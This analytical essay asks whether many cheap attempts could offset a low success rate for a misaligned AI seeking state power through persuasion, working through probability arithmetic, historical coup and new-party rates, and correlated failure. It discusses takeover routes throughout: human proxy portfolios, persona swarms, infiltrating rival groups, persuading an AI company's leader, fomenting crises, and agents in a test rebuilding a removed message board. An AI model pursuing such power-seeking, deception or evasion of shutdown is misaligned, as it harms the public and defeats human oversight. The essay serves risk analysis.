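# Whether many cheap attempts make up for a low success rate when an AI seeks power through persuasion

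## The argument from numbers

A persuasion-led bid for power is an attempt to gain control of a state, or a comparably powerful institution, mainly by winning followers and allies, starting with little money, force or official authority. Revolutionary parties, new religions and populist campaigns have begun this way. Most such attempts fail because the founder never reaches more than a small circle of people, the movement splits, a better-placed rival adopts its cause, or the police shut it down.

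Some people who think about the risks of artificial intelligence take comfort from this record. They worry about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system could want power because controlling a government would make almost any other goal easier to pursue and would let the system stop people from switching it off. An AI without soldiers or robots would have to get humans to act for it. Since nearly everyone who has tried to win control of a government through persuasion has failed, an AI that tried would probably fail too.

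The reply to a low success rate is that an AI can try more than once. A person has one career and perhaps two or three serious bids for power, but software can run in many copies, so a misaligned AI might back a thousand movements and need only one to win. Whether this reply works depends a good deal on what counts as an attempt. Here, an attempt is one bid for power that could succeed or fail on its own, such as building up a party in one country. A persona is an invented identity with a lasting character and history, used by an AI or a hidden human. A single post, account or persona is only part of an attempt. An AI's programme is all the attempts it runs.

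The argument makes the substantial assumption that the AI already seeks power. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* lists the prerequisites. The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, which people often fail to do. It must know enough about the world to recognise the paths to takeover and what it would gain from them. The criteria it uses to evaluate plans must also favour taking one of those paths.

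Persuasion is a plausible way for an AI to seek power because current systems are already good at a version of it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers measured changes in people's views on policy and in how much they might give to charity. AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text, and the humans matched them only when the researchers artificially constrained the AI. This is a strong result about conversations, but the experiments did not test for the loyalty needed to build a movement, which must last for years among people who also hear from the other side.

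### A portfolio of human proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* clearly states the argument from numbers. It is a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and it grew out of the writer's conversation with a friend who doubted that an AI could gain power through persuasion.

The friend held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", by analogy with finance, where easy profits are rare because other traders have already taken them. If some speech or tactic reliably won control of a country, an ambitious human would have used it by now, and rivals would have learned to block it. The friend also argued that society reacts. A hacker who finds a flaw in an operating system can go from no access to full control in a moment, with no reaction from the machine, but humans notice strange events, even ones they cannot explain, and push back.

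The writer answers by citing Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte. If a human could rise to national power, so could an artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Such an AI could back one person's rise or, as the writer thinks more realistic, spread its support over "a portfolio of human proxies". The writer uses the historical cases to show the minimum that is possible, but does not expect events to go this way and imagines much quicker routes.

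One objection is that even dictators work within a political economy that limits them. The writer replies that Stalin still got the bomb, since a twentieth-century dictator could order his subjects to build whatever the military needed, and that an AI with that much power could go on to build whatever would let it do without humans. A more serious objection is luck. Perhaps Lenin and the others were influential only because a crisis happened to favour them, in which case nobody could engineer the result. The writer accepts that luck played a part but gives several reasons to think the part was smaller than it looks. Leninism is in large part advice on how to destabilise a stable society. Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and an AI can wait for years too. AI may itself cause the crisis, for example through unemployment. And an explicit, planned desire for power is rare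 in the population but much more common among dictators, which suggests that planning helped them gain power.

This last reason shows that ambition and method raise the odds of success, but not whether they raise them from one in a hundred million to one in a million or to one in ten. The writer seems to see this gap, because the argument next concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. The writer replies that, to the extent that luck matters, the AI can try many people, "doubling down on those proxies who make progress".

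The writer thinks enough proxies would be available, and cites "AI psychosis", an informal name for cases in which people under a chatbot's influence lose touch with reality and act out of character. Some have wrecked their lives for nothing more than a feeling of historical importance. The writer grants that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects more capable models to influence others too. These cases are fair evidence that an AI could recruit proxies, but weak evidence that those proxies could win power, since a person who has lost touch with reality is a poor candidate to lead a country.

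The post also describes a narrower plan, in which the AI persuades the head of a leading AI company and, through the company's products, gains access to software everywhere and a way to reach almost a billion users. There are only a handful of such people, so making many attempts helps little, and the plan depends on the AI's chance of persuading each one.

### A thousand plans at once

In a separate forum discussion about what a concrete AI takeover plan would look like, one commenter reached the same idea through an analogy with chess. The commenter, who admitted to not playing chess, had heard that chess programs can be recognised by how quickly they change plans, while human players settle on a couple of attacking ideas and stay with them. The commenter argued that human organisations need a simple grand strategy that everyone can coordinate around, such as an amphibious landing in northern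 France. An AI has far more working memory, so its plan might consist of a thousand plans running together. The commenter was describing fairly weak AIs that could still be dangerous, and thought that people would simply lose to a superintelligence.

The commenter then passed on a good objection that someone had sent privately. Agents built on language models are particularly bad at planning over the medium term and at recovering when a plan goes wrong, but the argument assumes that planning is easy for them. The first AIs able to threaten anyone might be unusually poor planners for their overall ability. In that case, they could make a thousand plans, but the plans would be bad.

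Evidence from the summer of 2026 weakens this objection somewhat. Baronchelli (2026), in *AI: the swarm is here*, recounts how agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test found that they could leave one another messages in a software repository, and built a message board there to share discoveries, credentials and work assignments. When OpenAI removed it, they made another out of directory names. Their coordination lasted days and weeks and got them into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So agents can recover from at least one kind of setback. Baronchelli adds that this was a security failure and shows nothing about swarms manipulating an electorate. The setting also suited the agents, because an exploit either works or does not, whereas a political organiser may wait years to learn whether a plan was any good.

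Another participant in the forum discussion imagined how a strong AI might make many attempts at once. It could run a separate plan for each country, and these would hardly interfere with one another. Within one country it could infiltrate a hundred groups, try to win the leadership of each, and only then back the groups it had captured. Every rival for a leadership post might get advice by phone from a mysterious friend, and all the friends would be the same AI. This goes further than making many attempts, because the AI would have a proxy in place whoever won, though it would still need the winner to keep taking its calls.

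### What one operator could run

A more cautious literature deals with the tools such a programme would use. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content. The agents also adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and work across platforms. A single adversary, they write, "could operate thousands of AI personas". The swarm may also run millions of small A/B tests, in which different people see different versions of a message and the operator keeps the version that does better. Schroeder and colleagues have a human group or a state in mind as the adversary, but a misaligned AI could use the same tools.

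The article separates documented trends from projections, and it presents the thousands of personas and millions of tests as projections, using "could" and "may". Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. The documented trends include the deepfakes that appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs. They also report that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its influence operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI removes, and note that the agency also aimed to spread distrust, which measures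 of opinion and turnout would miss.

In the article's 2025 preprint, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) were bolder on one point, writing that an adversary "can" operate thousands of personas, but more guarded on others. They expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term, said that self-optimising swarms would need measurable feedback to improve, and noted that field experiments find modest shifts in attitude, if any. Jonas Kunst, the article's last author, said of the work in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), "We're not predicting outcomes".

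If the "thousands of personas" all cheer for one candidate, they are parts of one attempt, not thousands of attempts. They may improve that candidate's chances, but they do not give the AI a second candidate. Similarly, the A/B tests improve a message but do not add attempts. The swarm literature supports the claim that some ingredients of an attempt are becoming cheap. Other ingredients include offices, trusted local organisers and a party that turns up to vote, and the article does not claim that these have become cheap.

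The sceptical friend also has some support here. Kevin Leyton-Brown, another co-author, told UBC Computer Science that swarms would likely reduce trust in unknown voices on social media, which could help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to get through. An AI that seeks power through persuasion starts, by definition, as an unknown voice. If society reacts in this way, every later bid of this kind becomes harder, including bids by the AI that caused the reaction.

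### The arithmetic

Let p be the success rate per attempt, that is, the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with chance 1 − p. Now suppose that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the others. Two attempts then both fail with chance (1 − p)², and n attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^n. At least one succeeds in every other case, so

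chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). The chance of at least one success is therefore roughly 1 − e^(−np), and it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successes.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
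| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

These numbers and all the worked figures that follow illustrate how the reasoning works. They are not estimates of risk, and nobody knows the true value of p or n. For a sense of scale, an AI that backed five separate bids in each of the 193 member states of the United Nations would make 965 attempts.

In the column for 1,000 attempts, a programme with a 1% success rate per attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once, although each attempt will probably fail. At 0.1%, the programme still succeeds more often than not. Its chance of success falls below one in ten at a rate of 0.01%, and to 1% at a rate of 0.001%.

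When the success rate p equals 1/n, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is about 63%, however large n is. If the rate is ten times lower, the chance is 9.5%, and if it is a hundred times lower, the chance is 1%. A low success rate is therefore reassuring only if it is far below 1/n. Knowing that most bids fail, or even that ninety-nine in a hundred fail, is far from enough to show this unless there is also reason to think that n is small.

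The chance of at least one success is at most np, where n is the number of attempts and p is their average chance of success, whether or not the attempts are independent. A tiny np therefore means that success is very unlikely, but a large np makes success likely only if the attempts do not all succeed or fail together.

In the friend's efficient market, competition explains why each contender's chance is low, but it does not make it unlikely that some contender wins, and states do change hands. It would be new for one actor to hold a large share of the entries. Suppose that a country has one opening for an outsider, that 9,000 human-led movements want it, and that an AI enters 1,000 equally matched movements. Each movement has a chance of one in 10,000, so the AI's total chance is 10%. But p, the chance of each movement, now depends on how many others enter. A commenter under *Slightly-Super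 Persuasion Will Do* called the pursuit of power over others a zero-sum game and predicted that many more people would join in if AI levelled the playing field. If the human-led movements grow to 90,000, the AI's chance falls to about 1.1%. The best version of the efficient-market view is therefore that p falls as persuasion gets easier, so np rises much more slowly than n.

Doubling down, by contrast, makes a large n more practical by reducing the effort it takes. Imagine that a bid has to pass three stages (gathering a following, winning a local office, taking the state), which take 1, 10 and 100 units of effort, and that one bid in ten passes each stage, which gives p = 0.1%. Committing the full effort to 1,000 bids from the outset would take 111,000 units. An AI that commits effort to each stage only when a bid reaches it would expect to use 1,000 units on the first stage, 1,000 on the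 hundred bids that reach the second, and 1,000 on the ten that reach the third. That is 3,000 units for the same 63% chance that at least one bid succeeds. The saving depends on bids failing before they have used much effort. If most of the effort comes at the beginning, in the years of building trust before anyone can tell whether the movement will grow, most of the saving disappears.

### Six premises

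The formula is beyond dispute, but drawing a conclusion about AI from it requires accepting six further claims. A reader who rejects any of them has reason to adjust the answer, sometimes up and sometimes down.

1. **The human rate carries over to AI.** The record describes people with bodies, reputations and limited stamina. Another commenter under the LessWrong post observed that the same words persuade differently when they come from a large, frightening man, from a small child, or from what listeners take to be an AI.

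2. **The attempts are independent.** A thousand bids by one AI may share a flaw or run into the same obstacle, and then they fail together.

3. **Failures do not stop later attempts.** The formula lets the AI lose 999 times and carry on. Somebody may notice one of the failures and act on it.

4. **Learning does not favour the defenders.** The AI can study what went wrong, and so can platforms, parties, police forces and voters.

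5. **Cheapness does not lower the rate.** If p comes from movements to which people gave decades of their lives, it may not apply to one that an AI set up in an afternoon.

6. **One success is enough.** Winning a single state may or may not give an AI what it wants. One reader of the post asked what an AI that still needed humans to run civilisation would do with its new power, and how the outcome would differ from a chief executive imposing a set of values on everyone else. Another answered that it would convince people that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could run things without humans, and only then take over.

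## What the historical success rate measures

History is the obvious source for choosing a row in the table of success rates above, but turning "most bids for power fail" into a number requires deciding what counts as a bid and what counts as winning.

A success rate is the share of attempts of a given kind, made in a given period, that succeeded. Here an attempt begins when someone starts recruiting followers to take control of a state, and it ends when the leaders win control, give up or lose their following. It succeeds if the leaders come to direct the government, rather than just holding a few seats or ministries.

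### One attempt or two

Adolf Hitler tried to seize power in Munich in November 1923, failed, went to prison, and became chancellor of Germany in January 1933. The putsch and his later campaign were two attempts, because the putsch could have succeeded without the campaign, and the campaign could still have failed. Counting attempts gives a success rate of one in two, while counting leaders gives one in one. The attempts were not independent, because Hitler began the second with the fame he had gained from the first.

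Either way of counting works, as long as p and n both use the same one. Suppose 1,000 leaders make two bids each and four of them win. The rate is 0.4% per leader and about 0.2% per bid. An AI that makes 2,000 bids with the same prospects should expect about four successes, whether they are counted as 2,000 bids at 0.2% or as 1,000 careers of two bids each at 0.4%. Multiplying 2,000 bids by the rate per leader wrongly gives eight. This mistake is easy to make because historians mostly write about people and parties, while people discussing AI tend to count copies and personas.

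The same problem arises when parties change their names. Nason (2026), in *Are New Parties Shut Out of the UK House of Commons*, identifies parties by name, so he counts a rebranded party that wins seats as new. For example, the Brexit Party won no seats in the Commons, became Reform UK, and then won some. If his list also included losing parties, counting by name would give one failure and one success, while counting by the people involved would give a single, longer attempt.

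*Imitating the newcomer* (Otjes, 2012), a doctoral thesis on Dutch politics, classifies new parties by who founded them. A "divorce" is founded by a leading politician or an organised faction that leaves an established party. A "marriage" is a merger of established parties, and a "transformation" is founded by nearly all the leaders of one existing party. Every other new party is a "birth", and only a birth clearly resembles a persuasion-led bid for power. For example, the first new party to enter the Dutch parliament after the Second World War was a divorce whose founder had twice been minister of colonial affairs.

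The choice of which parties to count as newcomers can change the conclusion. Otjes counts 173 parties that tried to enter the Dutch parliament after 1946. One was the Christian Democratic Appeal, founded in 1977 as a merger of three old parties that had governed for much of the century. It went on to spend more than two decades in government, so counting it as a newcomer makes it seem that newcomers can govern almost at once.

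Coalitions are harder to classify. A party that joins one has some power but does not direct the government, so it has not yet succeeded by the definition above, though it may later. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, only two other Nazis sat in his cabinet, and the conservatives who had let him into government expected to control him. An observer could reasonably have recorded a shared government at that point, but by July the Nazis were the only legal party.

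The measured success rate therefore also depends on when a researcher stops counting. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom first won seats in the Dutch parliament in 2006 and got its first ministers in 2024, so a count that ended between those years would miss its entry into government. Recent attempts have had little time to succeed, so counting them all as failures makes the rate too low.

Missing failures have the opposite effect and make the measured success rate too high. A group that met in somebody's flat for two years and dissolved without leaving any record made a failed attempt that researchers can't count.

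### Coups and new parties

Researchers have counted coups more thoroughly than most other bids for power. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, list 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup attempt therefore counts as a failure, because the plotters removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

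Powell and Thyne admit that a week is a somewhat arbitrary threshold. They considered the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane's stricter test, which requires plotters to install a government of their own choosing, but rejected it because outsiders can rarely tell what plotters wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, the leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

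Coups are useful here mainly as a contrast. The plotters start inside the state, often with weapons, and they choose when to act. Failure may mean prison or death, so plotters who see poor odds have good reason to wait. The 49.7% success rate comes from attempts by people who already had some power and thought the time was right.

The rate also excludes plots that never came into the open. Powell and Thyne took candidate events from 14 earlier datasets and discarded some of them, including 167 in which nobody had openly tried to seize control. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 227 in 624, or 36%. That figure is rough, because some of the plots were only rumours and governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. It also leaves out plots that nobody discovered.

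The success rate also depends on who counts as a plotter. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win enough support in the army. A definition limited to plots by soldiers would leave out his attempt. Powell and Thyne warn that such definitions tend to favor successful coups, since civilians often start a coup and the army then decides whether it succeeds.

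New parties are closer to a persuasion-led bid, because many of their founders start outside the state and all of them have to win people over. The Netherlands has a relatively open political system, but *Waiting in the wings* (Krouwel and Lucardie, 2008) reports that only 10 of the 63 new parties since 1989 had won a seat in parliament. Three of the ten disappeared after one term. Two took part in a government, but neither led one, since every Dutch prime minister in those years came from the Christian Democrats or Labour.

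| Attempts counted | Test of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Overt coup attempts, 1950–2010 (Powell and Thyne) | Held power for seven days | 227 of 457 (49.7%) |
| The same, plus 167 alleged coups without an overt attempt | Held power for seven days | 227 of 624 (36%) |
| New Dutch parties since 1989 (Krouwel and Lucardie) | Won a seat in parliament | 10 of 63 (16%) |
| The same parties | Took part in a government | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |
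| The same parties | Led a government | 0 of 63 (0%) |

The last three rows describe the same 63 parties and differ only in how they define success. Success rates also vary by place and period when the definition stays the same. A third of the 12 coup attempts in Europe succeeded, compared with 56% of the 59 in Asia. Of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010, 12 succeeded. Rates from samples this small can vary widely by chance, so these differences are weak evidence that place or period affects success.

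### Attempts too small for the record

Of the 63 Dutch newcomers, ten won a seat, and two of those ten went on to join a government. That is 3.2% of all newcomers, but 20% of those that won a seat. A researcher who counted only the newcomers that won a seat would report a success rate more than six times as high.

Much of the research on new parties starts with those that won seats. Nason includes a party only once it wins seats, because groups that win none are often hard to define and identify. He finds 41 new parties in the 25 general elections since 1929 but doesn't count how many tried. *New party parliamentary entry in Western Europe, 1960-2010* (Bolin, 2014) records 175 first entries into parliament in 238 elections across 18 countries. Bolin calls the average newcomer's chances slim, but he doesn't count the newcomers that ran either.

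Other researchers have followed parties after they first entered parliament. In *New parties in old party systems*, Bolleyer (2014) examines why some of 140 new parties that entered national parliaments in 17 democracies lasted and others did not. *The Life and Death of New Political Parties in the Low Countries* follows 30 that entered parliament in the Netherlands or Belgium between 1950 and 2003. Both samples are suited to studying what happens to parties in parliament, but they can't be used to estimate a new party's chance of getting in because they leave out the parties that never did.

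*New kids on the ballot* (Wieringa and Meijers, 2022) argues that most studies of new-party success suffer from selection bias because they leave out unsuccessful parties, for which good data are scarce. Its own analysis covers every party that has run in a Dutch national election since 1946.

Even a complete list of parties on the ballot begins late in the life of an attempt. A founder first has to find candidates and enough supporters to get the party registered. Let q be the chance that a small beginning grows large enough to enter the record, and let s be the success rate among recorded attempts. If every success passes through the record, then

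p = q × s.

The studies measure s at best, but the relevant rate for an AI starting from nothing is p. Suppose that one founding group in twenty reaches the ballot (an invented figure) and that 3.2% of those on the ballot reach government. Then s is 3.2% and p is 0.16%. The gap between s and p is larger for datasets of mass campaigns, which include a movement only once it has a large following.

This correction supports the comforting view, because the success rate for all attempts that start small must be lower than the rate for those that grew large enough to be counted, but it does not show how much lower.

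### What a record of failures can prove

Suppose that a researcher has found N attempts and that none succeeded. The true rate may still be above zero, because attempts with a small chance of success will often all fail. For independent attempts with the same chance p, the chance of seeing no success is again (1 − p)^N. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance to 5%:

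(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N.

The last step again replaces ln(1 − p) with −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and 3/N is a 95% upper bound on the rate, not a best guess. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, the researcher would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The true rate may be far lower, but N failures are too few to show it.

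For the 63 Dutch newcomers, none of which led a government, the bound is 3/63, or about 4.8%. That is too high to show that an AI making a thousand attempts would probably fail. A researcher would need 30,000 recorded attempts with no successes to lower the bound to 0.01%, and at that rate 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a one-in-ten chance of producing at least one success. In general, bounding the AI's overall chance at about one in ten requires thirty recorded failures for every attempt it might make, so 10,000 attempts would require 300,000.

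No record described here is nearly large enough. The Netherlands had 173 parties in over six decades of elections. Powell and Thyne found 2,141 potential coup events worldwide in 14 sources, before removing duplicates and errors. A longer record would also have to consist of similar attempts, because adding medieval pretenders to modern parties would raise the number of attempts, N, without revealing much about either group. Some attempts in history have also succeeded, and a single success in the record raises the upper bound on the success rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N.

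Defenders of the comforting view can reasonably reply that the historical record may overstate the success rate. Historians know about nearly all the successes because people notice when somebody takes over a state, but most of the failures may be lost. If half a million groups of outsiders tried to take control of a state in a century and fifty succeeded, the success rate would be 0.01%. Both numbers are invented, but half a million attempts is hard to rule out.

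The count of attempts reaches half a million only by including people who recruited fewer than ten followers. The more of them it includes, the less the average attempt resembles one by a capable AI. One can guess at the number of unrecorded failures and argue that the human success rate is very low, but nobody has measured it.

### From human attempts to AI attempts

An AI's success rate could differ from the human rate, even if the human rate were known exactly. Suppose the human rate is 0.01%. An AI making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success if each attempt were ten times as likely to succeed as a human's, but only a 1% chance if each were a tenth as likely. A wrong assumption about how an AI compares with humans can therefore matter as much as an error in the historical count.

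There are reasons to expect the AI to do better. It may be more skilled, since AI systems have already out-persuaded expert humans in text. It would also have far more labour, so it could hold millions of private conversations at once. A human candidate has to give much the same speech to everybody, and often stays vague to avoid losing anyone. A participant in one online discussion of superhuman persuasion imagined a politician who instead spends fifteen minutes alone with each voter and keeps volunteering opinions the voter already holds.

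Patience is a less certain advantage. Software does not age, so an AI could wait longer than the few decades a human leader has to find an opening. But developers replace their models often, so an AI that waits thirty years must either still exist by then or have successors that share its goals.

The sceptic who began that discussion doubted that extraordinary political talent exists. The sceptic argued that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and that there are no good examples of one person succeeding repeatedly in different political environments. Those who look like geniuses may just have been the right people at the right time. The sceptic also thought that politics has a low skill ceiling, meaning that extra ability soon stops making much difference, because politics is chaotic and people resist attempts to manipulate them. Chess, which has clear rules and little noise,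 has a high ceiling, so a few players beat everyone else.

That politicians rise only once or twice is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who wins a country seldom has a reason to give it up and start again as an unknown elsewhere. After escaping from Elba in 1815, Napoleon regained power within weeks of landing in France, but he was already the most famous man in the country. A fair test of political skill would be to place the same person, unknown, in twenty countries and count the wins. No human can take that test, but an AI that made attempts in twenty countries would come close.

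Research on parties gives some support to both sides. Bolin finds that institutional factors, such as electoral rules, help explain when new parties enter parliament, but adds that a party still has to take advantage of favourable conditions. Nason cites a study of 17 democracies by Bolleyer and Bytzek, who concluded that parties built by individual entrepreneurs without ties to existing groups were likely to do worse than parties with strong roots. This counts against an AI, which would start without a church, union or region behind it. It could back a group that already has roots, but such groups usually have their own leaders.

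The best-known historical argument on the other side concerns conquest. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considers three men who took over large regions with small forces: Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean. All three had soldiers, so these were not persuasion-led bids, but Kokotajlo thinks diplomacy accounted for much of their success.

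He thinks technology alone does not explain the conquests, and doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken Mexico. He suggests that the invaders also had more strategic and diplomatic cunning, gained from experience, and notes that Pizarro's strategy resembled Cortés's. If he is right, political skill can work in an unfamiliar country, which the sceptic doubts.

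Some readers objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases had caused most of the damage in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories.

The more important objection is that Kokotajlo picked successful cases. He had expected this, and argued that three such conquerors from one small part of Europe in one period could hardly be a coincidence. He also argued that there were few failures to leave out, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas. A critic answered that the Portuguese achieved nothing notable in Japan and even less in China, and that the Spanish had much less success against the Maya, who were more fragmented.

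The critic is right about the method, because the three conquests can't give a success rate without a list of all the expeditions. They do show that such takeovers are possible, which is roughly what Kokotajlo claims. They also show how badly an old rate can mislead when a new kind of contender arrives. An Aztec official who judged Cortés by the record of earlier rebels would have relied on a rate that was accurate for those rebels but did not apply to Cortés.

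Even if circumstances matter more than skill, as the sceptic argues, an AI could still gain power by making many attempts. The sceptic's example was sales, where, above a fairly low level of skill, the best predictors of success are finding the right audience and making many attempts. If politics works the same way, greater skill will not raise p very much. But an AI with a movement already under way in every country would not need to predict where the next opening will come. It would be shut out only if openings for outsiders are rare everywhere, or if the same conditions defeat all its movements at once.

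## Attempts that fail together

An AI with a movement in every country has many separate chances only if the movements do not all depend on the same conditions. Two throws of a die are independent because the result of one reveals nothing about the other, but one thunderstorm would ruin two open-air rallies held in the same city on the same afternoon. Correlated failure means that attempts fail together because of a shared cause, such as a flaw in their plan, an audience that does not want what they offer, or an obstacle that stops every challenger.

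The first table of success rates is based on the assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Without that assumption, the average success rate is not enough to work out the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

### Two worlds with the same average

In one hypothetical world, every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever happens to the others. In a second, there is a 10% chance that society is open to such attempts, perhaps because a lost war has discredited its leaders. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success if society is open and no chance if it is closed. A single attempt therefore has a 1% chance in both worlds, since 10% of 10% is 1%.

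In the first world, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n. In the second, it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^n), because no attempt can succeed unless society is open.

| Attempts | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | just under 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10% |

With ten attempts, the chance of success is similar in the two worlds. With a thousand, success is nearly certain in the first world, but in the second the chance can only approach 10%, however many attempts the AI makes. After the first few dozen attempts in the second world, more attempts would add almost nothing, and the AI would gain much more by making society more likely to be open, for example by helping to cause a crisis. Raising the chance that society is open from 10% to 20% would double the AI's maximum chance of success.

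The usual measure of how far two attempts share a fate is the correlation coefficient:

correlation = (chance that both succeed − p²) / (p × (1 − p)).

The correlation between two attempts is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. In the second world, two attempts both succeed with chance 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is ten times the figure for independent attempts. The correlation is 0.0009/0.0099, or about 0.09. Most people would call that weak, and it would be hard to notice in just two attempts, since the failure of one lowers the other's chance of success only from 1% to 0.91%. Yet over a thousand attempts, it lowers the chance of at least one success from near certainty to one in ten.

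### When nobody knows the rate

The success rate in the second world is either 10% or zero. In general p could be anything, and an observer can only say how likely each value is. If the attempts are independent once the true p is fixed, they all fail with chance (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over the possible values gives

chance of at least one success = 1 − E[(1 − p)^n],

where E stands for the average, with each possible rate weighted by its probability.

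The result is never higher than what the simpler formula gives for the average rate. For example, 100 attempts at a rate of exactly 1% have a 63% chance of producing a success. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is still 1%, but the chance falls to 43%. A 2% rate raises the chance of success by less than a zero rate lowers it, because at 1% the programme was already more likely than not to succeed.

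How much uncertainty matters depends on how much of it lies close to zero. Suppose first that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2%. Then suppose instead that it follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two attempts is 1/(a + b + 1). Setting a = 0.09 and b = 8.91 gives a mean of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, close to the second world's 0.09. The chance that all n attempts fail is then

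b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

Each fraction is the chance that an attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. It rises from 0.99 for the first attempt to about 0.9992 for the hundredth, because a run of failures is evidence that the success rate is low.

| Success rate per attempt (average 1% in every row) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
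|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 63% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 2%, all equally likely | 57% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Beta distribution, correlation 0.1 | about 20% | about 35% | about 47% |
| 10% with a chance of one in ten, otherwise zero | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under the Beta distribution, a thousand attempts give about the same chance of at least one success as 43 independent ones, and ten thousand give about the same chance as 63. This is because the distribution has a 55% chance of a true success rate below one in 10,000, offset by a small chance of a rate far above 1%.

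The last two rows have almost the same correlation but differ greatly at 10,000 attempts. A million attempts would raise the Beta figure to about 65% and leave the other at 10%. So for a very large programme, it matters whether success in a closed society is impossible or just extremely unlikely, and an observer can't tell which from a hundred failures.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove a general result about this kind of average. They study language models that make repeated attempts at a set of problems, and they count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. Their mathematics data come from the Pythia family of language models on 128 problems from a collection called MATH. For each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent.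 But the average of this chance over all the problems shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, roughly proportional to k^(−b) for k attempts and some fixed b.

The slow decline comes from a small number of very hard problems. After many attempts the model has solved all the easy problems at least once, so nearly all the remaining failures are on problems with tiny success rates. The theorem is that average failure follows a power law with exponent b if, near zero, the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. (Strictly, the theorem concerns the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.)

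For a Beta distribution, the exponent is a. In the example above, the chance that every attempt fails therefore falls like n^(−0.09). Ten times as many attempts cut that chance by only about 19%, and halving it takes about 2,200 times as many. When the success rate is spread evenly between 0 and 2%, the exponent is 1, so ten times as many attempts cut the chance to a tenth.

Applying this to bids for power means replacing the set of problems with the set of ways the world might be. A model that can't solve the hard problems still solves the easy ones, but a programme makes all its attempts in one world, and the average over possible worlds describes an observer's uncertainty about which one that is. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that their distributions have this shape partly because people design benchmarks to include a range of difficulties, and nobody designed politics to include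 such a range. The theorem relates the value of extra attempts to the shape of the uncertainty, but it doesn't establish which shape is right for bids for power.

### One mind behind every attempt

The founders of human movements have differed in upbringing, beliefs and habits, but a thousand attempts by one AI all have the same founder. If the AI misjudges how people in small towns treat strangers, it will make the same mistake in every small town.

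Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. If this pattern continues, the systems most capable of a bid for power would also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

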